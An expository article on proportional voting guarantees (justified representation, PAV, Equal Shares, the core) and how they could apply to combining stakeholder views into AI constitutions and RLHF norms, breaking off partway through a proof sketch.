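# Proportional influence over AI behaviour norms: justified representation, the core and proportional fairness

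## From many people's views to one set of norms

Proportional influence over AI behaviour means that when many people have a say in how a model behaves, each group of people who agree with one another should influence its behaviour in proportion to the group's size. The idea comes from elections, where many countries, especially in Europe, give parties parliamentary seats in proportion to their votes. Ireland uses a proportional method in which people vote for individual candidates instead of parties, and Edvard Phragmén and Thorvald Thiele devised other such methods in the 1890s. Computer scientists began to study these methods formally around 2015 and have since extended the principle to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend city money, and to repeated decisions.

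More recently, the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have had to decide how a model should handle medical questions and political arguments, and people disagree about both. The debate over how to combine their views goes back largely to a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, in which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should draw on the mathematical theory of voting.

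A *norm* here is a rule or standard of behaviour that a developer trains a model to follow. A *stakeholder* is a person whose views on the norms count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for everyone a system affects, including the general public, not just people with a commercial interest in it. In practice, a developer hears from a sample of stakeholders at best. The *aggregator* is whoever or whatever turns the stakeholders' reports into norms, such as a team of employees reading survey results, a voting rule or a training algorithm.

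### How norms reach a model

A model that has only been pretrained on internet text can write fluently, but some of its output is repetitive or harmful. Developers then adjust its behaviour to fit a set of norms, which they take from a written document or from people's judgments of sample answers. Most large developers use both.

The document is called a constitution or specification, and a *clause* is one written norm in it. Conitzer and colleagues describe how the original method, Constitutional AI, used such a document. After the model answers a prompt, the developer's software draws a principle from the constitution and prompts the model to revise its answer to follow it, then repeats this with another principle. The final revision becomes training data. Next, a separate model takes a prompt, some of the principles and two candidate answers, and estimates which answer is better. These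 estimates replace human judgments in the rest of the training.

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, replaced its list of standalone principles with a long text that explains the reasons for the values it wants, and kept fixed rules only for a few high-stakes matters such as help with biological weapons. Claude uses the text to generate training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. A constitution in this form is harder to divide up by vote, because a continuous argument can't be counted and shared out as easily as separate clauses.

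OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a text that is more like a list. It has hard rules that users and outside developers cannot override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Any employee may propose a change, a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version, and public feedback has led to many revisions. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its own text. At both companies, then, the people who combine different views into one set of norms are mostly staff.

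Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs no document. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores should satisfy

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

where r is the score. Two answers with equal scores should split the annotators evenly, and a lead of one point should win about 73 per cent of them. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) still calls RLHF the predominant method for language models.

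This procedure produces norms even though nobody writes them down. If most annotators prefer short answers, the model learns to be brief. Each answer gets only one score, however divided the annotators were, and they are often divided. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) quotes a survey in which agreement rates, among annotators or between annotators and researchers, range from 63 to 77 per cent. The standard fit treats the disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, which is reasonable when someone has misread an answer. But as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, when people want different things, fitting the score amounts to combining their preferences, so the training procedure contains a voting rule, though nobody chose it as one.

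### The proposal to use social choice theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, argue that AI developers already face the field's standard questions: whom to ask, what form the answers should take, and how to combine them. They argue that developers mostly settle these questions ad hoc, and they expect a more principled approach to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to be more accurate on factual matters, since a varied group is less likely to overlook something important.

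The theory does not supply a single correct method. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions unless it copies one person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options: four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. A third method, Ranked Pairs, elects B. All three methods treat voters equally, so requiring equal treatment does not determine the outcome.

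Their main practical suggestion is to add an explicit voting step to RLHF. Several people rank the same answers to a prompt, a rule the developer has openly chosen merges their rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In a variant, software predicts how different kinds of people would rate an answer and combines the predictions for a simulated population that mirrors the real one.

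Proportionality is a minor theme in that paper. It comes up as a way to elect representatives who give feedback on everyone's behalf, and in a remark about rules that pick several answers at once. Peters made it the central issue. Suppose 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. Merging the rankings separately for each prompt gives the majority its way on every prompt, and making the voting step explicit doesn't change this. Peters proposes tracking each rater across prompts and giving more weight to those who have been losing, which should produce emojis on about 40 per cent of prompts. Bachmann and colleagues apply similar thinking to written norms. They treat the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which the candidates are values and the winning set is the constitution.

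### Utilities, ballots and rankings

A stakeholder's *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how much they value it. An aggregator that knew everyone's utilities could compare outcomes directly, but it receives only reports, usually in one of two forms.

An *approval ballot* lists the options that a stakeholder finds acceptable, in no order. A *ranking* orders options from best to worst, and the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF are rankings of two options. If a stakeholder approves of five clauses, the ballot doesn't show which one they prefer. Ranking the five would show that, but not which of them the stakeholder finds acceptable. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) point out in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* that an annotator may find the second-ranked answer nearly as good as the first for one prompt, but find only the first acceptable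 for the next.

Voting theorists commonly derive a voter's utility from an approval ballot by counting the winners that the voter approves. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, define utility this way, as u_i(W) = |A_i ∩ W|, where A_i is the set of options on voter i's ballot and W is the winning set. The formula is convenient but fairly crude. Every approved clause is worth exactly one, and a clause that a stakeholder finds abhorrent is worth zero, the same as a clause about which the stakeholder has no opinion. This simplification may do little damage when the winners are committee members, but it is more serious when they are rules about how a machine talks to people.

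### Ten places for a hundred people

A developer wants a constitution of ten clauses and consults 100 stakeholders, who fall into groups of 60, 30 and 10. There are thirty candidate clauses, and each group's members all approve the same ten, which nobody else approves. The 60 might want direct answers with few warnings, the 30 more caution about health and money, and the 10 a model that respects the practices of their religion. A *slate* is a fixed number of clauses chosen together, here ten.

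The obvious procedure is to count approvals and take the ten clauses with the most.

| Group | Approvals for each of its clauses | Places if approvals decide | Places in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 stakeholders | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 stakeholders | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 stakeholders | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Every clause of the largest group has more support than any clause of the other two, so the 60 fill the whole slate and the other 40 people get nothing they asked for. The proportional slate is based on a *quota*, the number of stakeholders that entitles a group to one place. With 100 stakeholders and ten places, the quota is 100/10 = 10, so the groups are entitled to six, three and one places. If a new member of the largest group replaced one member of the smallest, the remaining nine would be one person short of a place.

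The all-majority slate produces more total utility. If each clause a person approves counts as one unit, it yields 60 × 10 = 600 units, while the proportional slate yields 60 × 6 + 30 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 460. An aggregator who cares only about the sum should choose the all-majority slate. The case for proportionality therefore has to rest on how utility is spread across people, or on doubts about whether these units measure anything that can be added up.

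Real consultations are messier than this example. Groups overlap, since the same person may side with different people on privacy and on humour, and the aggregator has no list of who belongs to which group. A useful guarantee therefore has to protect groups that can be identified only from the ballots.

### Places, occasions and vetoes

Six, three and one are shares of places on a slate. Dividing places this way works when the norms are compatible, as a clause about warnings and a clause about religious practice are. The guarantees for this case are *justified representation* and the stronger *extended justified representation*, which protect groups whose members approve the same clauses, and the *core*, which requires that no group could do better by taking its share of the places and filling them itself. Groups with equal numbers of places can still have unequal influence. In a document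 like OpenAI's, a hard rule binds everyone but a default stops applying as soon as a user objects, and some clauses affect most conversations while others come up once in ten thousand.

Some norms exclude each other, since a single answer cannot both include and omit emojis. The groups can then share a *mixture*, which divides probability, budget or occasions among the options, so that the 60 get their way 60 per cent of the time, the 30 get theirs 30 per cent and the 10 get the rest. Language models suit this because they already choose their words partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues add that always giving the same reply to a controversial question will leave out one side's considerations. Hazon and colleagues count the shares in rounds of decision-making. If a quarter of the voters agree with one another in twelve rounds, then in at least three rounds the winner must be one that some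 member of the group approves. Bachmann and colleagues suggest sharing out training data too, by letting stakeholders vote on what proportion of it should come from each type of source. *Proportional fairness* and *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's utilities, are the measures designed for mixtures, and there is also a version of the core for mixtures.

Mixtures work badly for some norms. If a model gives instructions for a dangerous chemical on 10 per cent of occasions, anyone who wants them can ask twenty times and will probably get them. Here the developer needs one rule that always holds, so the stakeholders can divide only the power to block options. Under a *proportional veto*, a group with x per cent of the stakeholders can rule out up to about x per cent of the options. If there were a hundred possible versions of the chemicals rule, from very strict to very lax, the group of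 30 could rule out just under thirty of them. The *proportional veto core* consists of the versions that no group can block. Bachmann and colleagues mention it for a related problem, choosing a model's architecture, where the public could exclude designs it finds unacceptable and leave the final choice to engineers.

### What the aggregator cannot see

All of these guarantees face the problem that utilities are private. Suppose that 60 people prefer version A of a norm and 40 prefer version B. If everyone values their preferred version at 1 and the other at 0, A yields 60 units of utility and B yields 40. But if the 60 value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40 still value B at 1 and A at 0, then A yields 60 and B yields 54 + 40 = 94. The rankings are identical in both cases, but the better choice is different. Halpern and colleagues describe a starker example in which each annotator makes only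 one comparison. A population that is indifferent between two answers and a population split evenly into two strongly opposed camps both produce a 50–50 result.

Asking people for numerical ratings helps less than one might hope, because people can exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and suspects that the two others will give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, while a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, closer to what that evaluator wants. Taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate in this case, but it also discards most of the information about how strongly people feel, which the ratings were meant to capture.

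The other obstacle is defining the options. An election starts from a known set of candidates, but Conitzer and colleagues note that for a language model it is hard even to say what the candidates are. They could be all possible settings of the network's parameters, which no voter could assess, or all possible answers to a prompt, a set that Halpern and colleagues call "effectively unbounded". Using clauses as the candidates raises the same problem, since almost any sentence about conduct could be a clause.

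Suppose the developer's staff drafted the thirty candidate clauses in the example of the hundred stakeholders, and none of the clauses addressed the concerns of the group of 10. Its members would approve nothing, so a guarantee based only on approved clauses would give them no protection, and a slate with nothing for them would satisfy it. Whoever writes the candidates has influence before anyone votes, and a voting rule applied afterwards cannot correct for that influence. The aggregator would have to get the missing clauses by asking stakeholders to propose their own or by having a language model draft them from what people have said.

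## Representation for groups that approve the same clauses

For three groups that shared no clauses, the proportional split was clearly six, three and one. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) also covers overlapping groups that nobody has listed, by considering every possible set of voters. A slate passes the paper's test if no set of voters that is large enough, and agrees on enough clauses, has a fair complaint about it.

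### What the guarantees promise

Suppose n stakeholders submit approval ballots to choose a slate of k clauses, so the quota is n/k. The slate provides *justified representation* (JR) if every group of at least n/k stakeholders who all approve some common clause has at least one member who approves a clause on the slate.

*Extended justified representation* (EJR) generalises JR to larger groups that agree on more clauses. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if a group of at least ℓ · n/k stakeholders has at least ℓ approved clauses in common, then at least one member must approve ℓ or more clauses on the slate, so that u_i(W) ≥ ℓ for some i in the group. JR is the case ℓ = 1.

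The slate that gave all ten places to the 60 fails JR, since the 30 and the 10 each fill a quota and share clauses but get none of them. A slate divided eight, one and one passes, because JR requires only that at least one member of each such group gets one clause they approve. That slate fails EJR because the 30 get one place instead of three. Under EJR, the 60 fill six quotas and share ten clauses, so at least one of them must get at least six, and they all do because their ballots are identical. The same reasoning gives the 30 at least three places and the 10 at least one, which fills all ten places.

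A group's entitlement depends on how much its members agree as well as on its size. If the 30 had only two clauses in common, EJR would entitle them to two places. Becker and colleagues also discuss a newer version, EJR+, which requires only one shared clause, as long as the slate omits it. Thirty people whose single common clause is missing would then be entitled to a slate on which one of them approves three other clauses.

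Aziz and colleagues show why the guarantee to "at least one member" of a group cannot always be extended to every member. Suppose nine stakeholders must choose three of four clauses, a to d. Two people approve only a, one a and b, one only b, one b and c, one only c, one c and d, and two only d. Each clause has exactly three supporters, which is the quota, and at least one of them approves nothing else. Satisfying every member would therefore take all four clauses, but there are only three places.

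The guarantee also covers subgroups, which makes it stronger than it sounds. Suppose 60 people whose ballots are not identical are entitled to six places. One member is sure to have at least six approved clauses. The other 59 still fill five quotas, so one of them has at least five, and the argument repeats for those who remain. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) uses this argument to show that a group entitled to ℓ places averages at least (ℓ − 1)/2 approved clauses per member. For the 60 people, that minimum is 2.5, well below six, and some of them may still get none.

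EJR can rule out a slate that gives every stakeholder a clause they approve. In another example from Aziz and colleagues, eight stakeholders fill four places. Four clauses have two supporters each, and one supporter in every pair also approves two further clauses, a and b. Choosing the first four clauses would give everybody exactly one approved clause. EJR forbids this slate because the four people who share a and b fill two quotas, so at least one of them must get two approved clauses. Adding a or b means dropping one of the first four, which leaves the person who approved only that clause with nothing. A weaker guarantee, *proportional justified representation*, allows the original slate because it counts all the clauses that the group's members approve between them.

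An outsider could also audit JR more easily than EJR. For JR, the auditor need only take each omitted clause, count its supporters who approve nothing on the slate, and see whether they reach the quota. Checking EJR is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set of ballots.

### Proportional Approval Voting

Thiele's rule of 1895, now called *Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV), meets EJR by giving each person less credit for every further clause they win. A stakeholder who approves j clauses on the slate contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j points, and PAV selects the slate with the most points in total. In the example with groups of 60, 30 and 10, each further clause for a group adds the following:

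| Group | 1st clause | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 stakeholders | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 30 stakeholders | 30 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 stakeholders | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The ten largest numbers are those of at least 10, with six in the top row, three in the middle and one at the bottom. The corresponding slate scores 212 points, while a slate that gives all ten clauses to the group of 60 scores about 176.

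PAV always meets EJR. To see why, suppose a group of ℓ · n/k people shares ℓ clauses, yet each member has fewer than ℓ approved clauses on the slate. Some shared clause must be missing, and adding it would give every member at least 1/ℓ of a point, or at least n/k in total. Removing a clause takes 1/j of a point from each person who approves it, where j is the number of clauses on the slate that the person approves. Summed over all k clauses, these losses are at most one point per person, or n overall, so removing the least valuable clause lowers the score by at most n/k. Swapping it for the missing clause therefore raises the score (ties need a little extra care), so PAV cannot have chosen this slate. Aziz and colleagues also show that no other sequence of weights guarantees EJR. If the jth weight is above 1/j for any j, small groups can lose even JR, and if it is below 1/j, large groups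 can lose EJR.

When ballots overlap, the best slate can no longer be read from a table, and finding it is NP-hard. Thiele's own shortcut, which adds the best clause at each step, can violate even JR when there are six or more places. Another shortcut starts from any slate and keeps making swaps that raise the score. It preserves the guarantee and runs in reasonable time.

### The Method of Equal Shares

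Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, introduced a rule that works with imaginary money. Every stakeholder starts with one unit. A clause costs n/k units, here ten, and only people who approve it can pay. In each round the rule finds the clause whose supporters can cover the price with the lowest cap q on what any one of them pays. If b_i is what person i has left, q is the smallest number for which

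Σ min(q, b_i) ≥ n/k,

where the sum runs over the clause's supporters. Anyone with less than q left pays all of it. The method stops when no group can afford another clause.

In the example, each of the 60 would pay one sixth of a unit for a clause, each of the 30 a third, and each of the 10 a whole unit. So the 60 buy first, and run out of money after six clauses. The 30 then buy three, and the 10 spend all their money on one, so the result is again six, three and one. The method, now called Equal Shares, also meets EJR on every set of ballots, and a computer can run it quickly.

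PAV and Equal Shares can choose differently when everyone approves some of the same clauses. Peters and Skowron show this with an example adapted from Phragmén's of 1899. There are five places and 4,000 voters, who all approve one common option. Of these voters, 3,000 also approve four options of their own, and the other 1,000 approve four different ones. Under PAV, the common option plus three for the larger group and one for the smaller scores 7,750 points. The common option plus four for the larger group scores 7,850, so PAV chooses that set and the smaller group gets nothing of its own. Under Equal Shares, each voter has a budget of one unit and pays 0.2 for the common option. With the remaining 0.8 each, the larger group can buy three options and the smaller group one.

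This matters for a constitution, which will probably contain many clauses that nearly everyone approves, such as one against lying. PAV counts those clauses towards a minority's share. Equal Shares charges everyone the same for them, but that can also hurt a small group. If all 100 people in the main example approve an honesty clause, each pays 0.1 units for it, and the group of 10 has nine units left, one short of the price of its own clause. This outcome still satisfies EJR, because the group approved the honesty clause. A developer could avoid the problem by adopting the unanimous clauses first and holding the vote only on the rest.

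PAV gives a stronger guarantee of average satisfaction than Equal Shares. Becker and colleagues' analysis implies that under PAV, members of a group entitled to ℓ places approve at least ℓ − 1 of the chosen clauses on average, so at least five for a group entitled to six. Masařík and colleagues note that under Equal Shares the average can be as low as (ℓ + 1)/2, or 3.5 for the same group.

### A group just under the quota

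If one of the 10 joins the largest group, the remaining nine are no longer guaranteed a clause, but they may still get one. Under PAV, their first clause adds 9 points and a seventh clause for the 61 adds about 8.7, so the slate stays at six, three and one.

Equal Shares at first leaves the tenth place empty, because the nine cannot raise ten units. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes how Wieliczka, a Polish town that used the method in 2023, dealt with leftover money. The organisers reran the count with slightly larger endowments until nothing more fitted into the budget. Here, that procedure gives the tenth place to the nine, who can fund their clause once everyone has about 1.11 units, while the 61 need about 1.15 each to fund a seventh. If one more person defects, making the groups 62, 30 and 8, both rules give the place to the largest group.

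The developer can also move the threshold by changing the number of clauses. With twenty instead of ten, the quota falls to five and the eight have a claim again. The number of clauses therefore determines which minorities EJR protects, even though setting it may look like an editorial matter.

### Near-duplicates and contradictions

All these guarantees depend on the number of clauses a group approves, not on their content. If the six clauses for the 60 are all rewordings of a request for direct answers, the group has its full share but gains little from it. Proportional rules at least limit the harm to other groups. When the aggregator only counts approvals, rewordings of a popular clause push everyone else's clauses off the slate, whereas under Equal Shares their supporters have to spend part of their voting budget on each one. Drafting also affects how many places a group can claim. Thirty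 people who share a single clause about medical caution can claim one place, but they can claim three if the drafter splits it into separate clauses on doses, symptoms and emergencies.

Contradictory clauses are a worse problem, because EJR can require a slate to include them. Suppose 60 people approve only "never use emojis" and 40 approve only "use emojis when the user does". Each group fills a quota, so JR, and therefore EJR, requires both clauses on the slate.

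Masařík and colleagues handle this by letting the organiser declare which sets of options are feasible, for instance those with at most one clause from each contradictory pair. They then define when a group S deserves ℓ places. For every feasible set T that other people might want, either S can add ℓ of its shared clauses to T and stay feasible, or

|S|/n > ℓ/(|T| + ℓ).

The inequality means that, for its size, S has a stronger claim to its ℓ clauses than everyone else has to T. *Base EJR* requires that at least one member of each such group get ℓ clauses they approve. There is always a slate that meets this requirement, whatever the constraints are.

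If the emoji question is decided alone, the majority's clause wins. The 40 deserve nothing, because 0.4 is less than 1/(1 + 1). If the same 40 people agree on ten such either–or questions, they deserve to win four, although separate votes would give them none. Skowron and Górecki prove in *Proportional Public Decisions* that PAV and Equal Shares give strong guarantees when the questions are independent.

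The choice of rule gets harder when one clause conflicts with several others. Suppose 51 people approve "answer in one sentence", and 49 approve both "explain the reasoning" and "mention alternatives". The last two clauses can be adopted together, but neither is compatible with the first. Base EJR entitles the 51 to their clause. Under PAV, that clause scores 51 points and the other two together score 49 × 1.5 = 73.5, so the smaller group gets both its clauses and the larger group gets nothing. Masařík and colleagues prove that PAV is guaranteed to respect such entitlements exactly when the constraints form a *matroid*, meaning that whenever one feasible set is smaller than another, some member of the larger can be added to the smaller without violating the constraints. Limits of one clause per pair, or per cluster of rivals, have this property if the clusters do not overlap. The example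 lacks it because neither of the other two clauses can be added to the one-sentence clause. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies yes-or-no questions whose answers restrict one another, and also finds limits.

The same device can handle near-duplicates by allowing only one clause from each cluster of rewordings. Somebody still has to draw up the clusters, and it is partly a matter of opinion whether "be brief" contradicts "be thorough".

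### Clauses that some people oppose

Approval ballots don't record opposition, but some consultations let voters express it. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* that when about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for an Anthropic constitution, they could approve, disapprove or abstain. Organisers who collect such ballots usually just subtract the disapprovals from the approvals.

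The paper's main example shows the problem with subtracting disapprovals from approvals. A slate has ten places, and 100 people vote on how to fill them. Sixty voters approve seventeen options, but the other 40 oppose seven of these. The 40 approve ten other options, to which the 60 are indifferent. Each of the 60's uncontested options has a net score of 60, each of the 40's options scores 40, and each contested option scores 20. The 60's ten uncontested options therefore fill the slate, and the 40 get nothing they approve.

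Whether this is unfair depends on what a no vote is worth. Kraiczy and colleagues first value keeping out an opposed option as much as electing an approved one. A group's claim is then its share of the electorate multiplied by the sum of the number of options it jointly opposes and the number it jointly approves (counting at most k approved options). For the 40, that is 0.4 × (7 + 10) = 6.8 units. PAV comes close to honouring such claims on average. It guarantees a group with a claim of ℓ units an average of at least (1 − ε)ℓ − 3/2, where ε = 2/(k + 4), and some loss of up to 3/2 is unavoidable under PAV. Yet in this example PAV selects the same slate as subtraction. Blocking seven options already gives each of the 40 seven units, so electing one of their own options would add 40/8 = 5 points and take a total of 60/10 = 6 from the 60.

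Under this interpretation, people can also waste their influence. Suppose five voters are filling one place. Three approve b and oppose a, the other two approve c, and nobody approves a. Under a version of Phragmén's rule in which voters earn money over time and can spend it to block options, the three use up their money blocking a, and the other two then elect c. Without the veto, b would have won. Kraiczy and colleagues propose ignoring vetoes against options that would lose anyway, but show that under either PAV or Phragmén's rule, sometimes no set of vetoes leaves out all the wasted ones and no others.

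Their alternative treats representation and blocking as separate rights. A "tax" raises the price of an opposed option to |A|/(|A| − |D|) times the normal price, where |A| is the number of supporters and |D| the number of opponents. In the example, the contested options cost three times as much as the others, and Equal Shares elects six of the 60's uncontested options and four of the 40's. The taxed rule satisfies a version of EJR in which each opponent of a clause cancels one supporter. It also limits how many contested options can win, in this example to two of the seven.

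This cancelling can leave minorities without representation. In the example with groups of 60, 30 and 10, a single opponent reduces the effective size of the group of 10 to nine and ends its claim. Twenty-one opponents do the same to the group of 30. The rule also discards any option with at least as many opponents as supporters, so a hostile majority can take away a minority's whole share by voting no.

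Kraiczy and colleagues recommend the equal-value reading for legislation and for selecting statements, and the separate-rights reading for city projects and representative bodies. A constitution is closer to legislation, so their advice would allow a document in which the 40 blocked every clause they opposed but got none they wanted. That seems defensible if the opposed clauses had a real chance of passing and would have done harm, but it is hard to defend if drafters added clauses that were bound to lose. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) uses no disapproval votes. It lets a large group block an option that none of its members approves if they approve many of the other options.

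### What happened in the cities

Cities have used Equal Shares for participatory budgeting. Each voter gets an equal notional share of the city's budget, and each project's price is what it would cost to build. PAV is a poor fit because projects with different costs break the matroid condition. The usual alternative to Equal Shares is to fund the most popular projects in order until the money runs out.

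Wieliczka held the first municipal vote using Equal Shares in April 2023. It distributed one million złoty, according to *Election Results*, a list of the cities that have used the method. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion*, Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) recounted the ballots under the usual rule. They found that Equal Shares had left markedly fewer voters without any influence on the outcome and had kept the southern part of the municipality from losing out entirely. The research team included Peters and Skowron, who invented the method.

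Aarau in Switzerland followed in June 2023, with a budget of 50,000 francs and 33 proposed projects. About 1,800 of its roughly 22,000 residents voted, each distributing ten points among the projects. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas the usual rule would have funded seven, and that every district received some money. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) also finds that the winning projects in Aarau represented residents' preferences more broadly.

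*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) recalculated 35 past budgets. Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness in the study but slightly lowered total voter satisfaction. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) finds, in data from earlier elections, that Equal Shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects.

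These comparisons all count the same ballots under two rules, so they can't show how people would have voted if they had expected the other rule. In Aarau, the city had also explained Equal Shares to voters beforehand. Still, the direction of the results is consistent. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that other cities have since adopted the method, including Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland.

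### From projects to norms

Aarau funded 17 projects instead of seven because the winning projects were cheaper on average. That gain has no counterpart in a constitution, since a slate of ten clauses has ten clauses under any rule. The rule could still leave fewer people with nothing they voted for, and it could protect groups as it protected places like southern Wieliczka. But officials can check whether a district got its share because its boundaries are set before the vote, and no such boundary identifies the people who want more caution about health.

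Another difference is that a city can say what a playground costs, while under Equal Shares a clause about tone uses as much of its supporters' voting budget as one about medical emergencies. A developer could vary the amount, but would have to decide how much each clause matters, which is much of what the stakeholders disagree about.

City projects also tend not to affect people who have no interest in them, since a library in one district rarely makes life worse in another. Kraiczy and colleagues mention an exception, in which residents of a Warsaw housing estate protested against a playground that had won the vote. Norms usually do affect people who didn't approve them. A clause about political arguments, for example, applies to everyone who brings up politics.

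The cities did encounter one practical problem that a developer should also expect. Half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, and their votes often went unused in the count. Świecie, another Polish town, therefore required at least three choices when it distributed 1,070,000 złoty among 22 projects later that year, as *Świecie 2023* reports. Under EJR, people who approve only one clause can claim at most one place, however many of them there are. A list of candidate clauses may run to hundreds, and the ballot of a stakeholder who reads only the first few will look like that of someone with few opinions.

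## The core, or whether a group could do better with its own share

Under extended justified representation, people can make a joint claim only to clauses that all of them approve. People whose views overlap less neatly can end up with less than their numbers would allow. Suppose 30 stakeholders are filling three places, so the quota is 10, and they fall into three groups of ten:

| Group | Approved clauses |
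|---|---|
| X | x, a, b |
| Y | y, b, c |
| Z | z, a, c |

A slate of x, y and z gives everyone one approved clause. It meets EJR, because no 20 people have two clauses in common. But a slate of a, b and c would give everyone two. EJR gives the 30 no claim to that slate because none of its clauses has the approval of all three groups. (The newer EJR+ does reject x, y and z: the 20 people in X and Y share clause b, which the slate omits, and none of them has two approved clauses.)

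The *core* removes the requirement that a group agree on particular clauses. A group S *blocks* a slate W if there is some set of clauses T for which

|S| ≥ |T| · n/k, and u_i(T) > u_i(W) for every i in S.

A group blocks a slate W by proposing a set of clauses T if the group is large enough to claim |T| places and every member would rather have T than the whole of W. A slate is in the core if no group blocks it. All 30 people can block x, y and z by proposing a, b and c. No group blocks a, b and c, so that slate is in the core. Anyone who objected to it would need three clauses they approve of. Claiming three places takes all 30 people, and no set of three clauses is approved in full by more than one group.

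Munagala, Shen and Wang (2022), in *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting*, describe the core as a kind of fair taxation. Each stakeholder contributes k/n of a place, and no group could have spent its contributions to suit all its members better. The comparison applies even if no group could actually leave and write its own constitution.

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, define *fully justified representation*, a guarantee between EJR and the core. If a group's share of the slate is large enough for a set of clauses of which every member approves at least ℓ, then at least one member must approve at least ℓ clauses on the slate. The core has no common threshold, so a group can object because one member would go from one approved clause to two and another from five to six.

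An objection counts only if every member of the group gains, because a looser requirement could leave no slate able to pass. Suppose four people each want a different clause and there are two places, so the quota is two. Whichever two people lose, they can claim one place and give it to one of them, which helps that person and leaves the other no worse off. If such objections counted, every slate in this example would fail.

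### A slate that PAV gets wrong

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) and Equal Shares both meet EJR, but neither always picks a slate in the core. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with three voters in which PAV fails, and it works the same way with three groups of 60. The slate has 18 places for 180 people, so the quota is again 10. The first two groups approve the same ten clauses, and each also approves one clause of its own. The third group approves eight other clauses.

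PAV chooses the ten shared clauses and all eight of the third group's. But the 120 people in the first two groups fill twelve quotas, so they could claim twelve places for all twelve of their clauses, which would give each person eleven instead of ten. The third group fills only six quotas but has eight places. This happens because PAV depends on how many approved clauses each person has, and people in the first two groups already have ten each. They get no extra places for the fact that each of their shared clauses serves twice as many people as a clause of the third group.

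Equal Shares gets this example right. After 120 people split the price of each shared clause, everyone has a sixth of a unit left, which is just enough for each of the two groups to buy its own clause. But it fails on other examples, as did every other rule researchers had tried.

### The existence theorem

For years nobody knew whether every set of approval ballots has a slate in the core, and papers written before September 2026 call this an open question. There were partial answers. PAV, with suitable tie-breaking, finds a core slate whenever there are at most eight places. In May 2026 Becker and colleagues proved that a core slate exists whenever the stakeholders submit at most seven different ballots, using a computer to enumerate tens of thousands of difficult cases.

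Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, used a computer to search for the electorate in which even the best slate comes closest to failing. In every case with up to seven candidates, whatever the ballots, some slate left every potential blocking group short of the size it needed by at least 1/(k(k + 1)) of the electorate.

In September 2026 Becker and colleagues proved that a core slate exists for any number of stakeholders, clauses and places. Their theorem also holds for the smaller quota n/(k + 1), which implies that the pattern Berker and colleagues found is general. With 100 stakeholders and ten places, the margin is 1/110 of the electorate, so under some slate, every potential blocking group is at least one person short.

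The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session with the three researchers. They were initially looking for an approximate result, and the model first reached a factor of about 2.07. They kept asking it to improve the bound and try other approaches, and it eventually found the exact theorem. The researchers suggested aiming for a property stronger than the core, then checked the proof and rewrote it for human readers. The existence theorem for the ordinary quota n/k also has a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

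### Payments that certify a slate

The proof gives every stakeholder one unit of imaginary money. Stakeholders pay some of it towards clauses on the slate that they approve, and keep the rest as a reserve. Unlike in Equal Shares, the payments do not have to cover a clause's full price, because they serve only as evidence about the finished slate. With q = n/k as the quota, they have to meet four conditions:

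1. Each person's payments and reserve add up to one unit.
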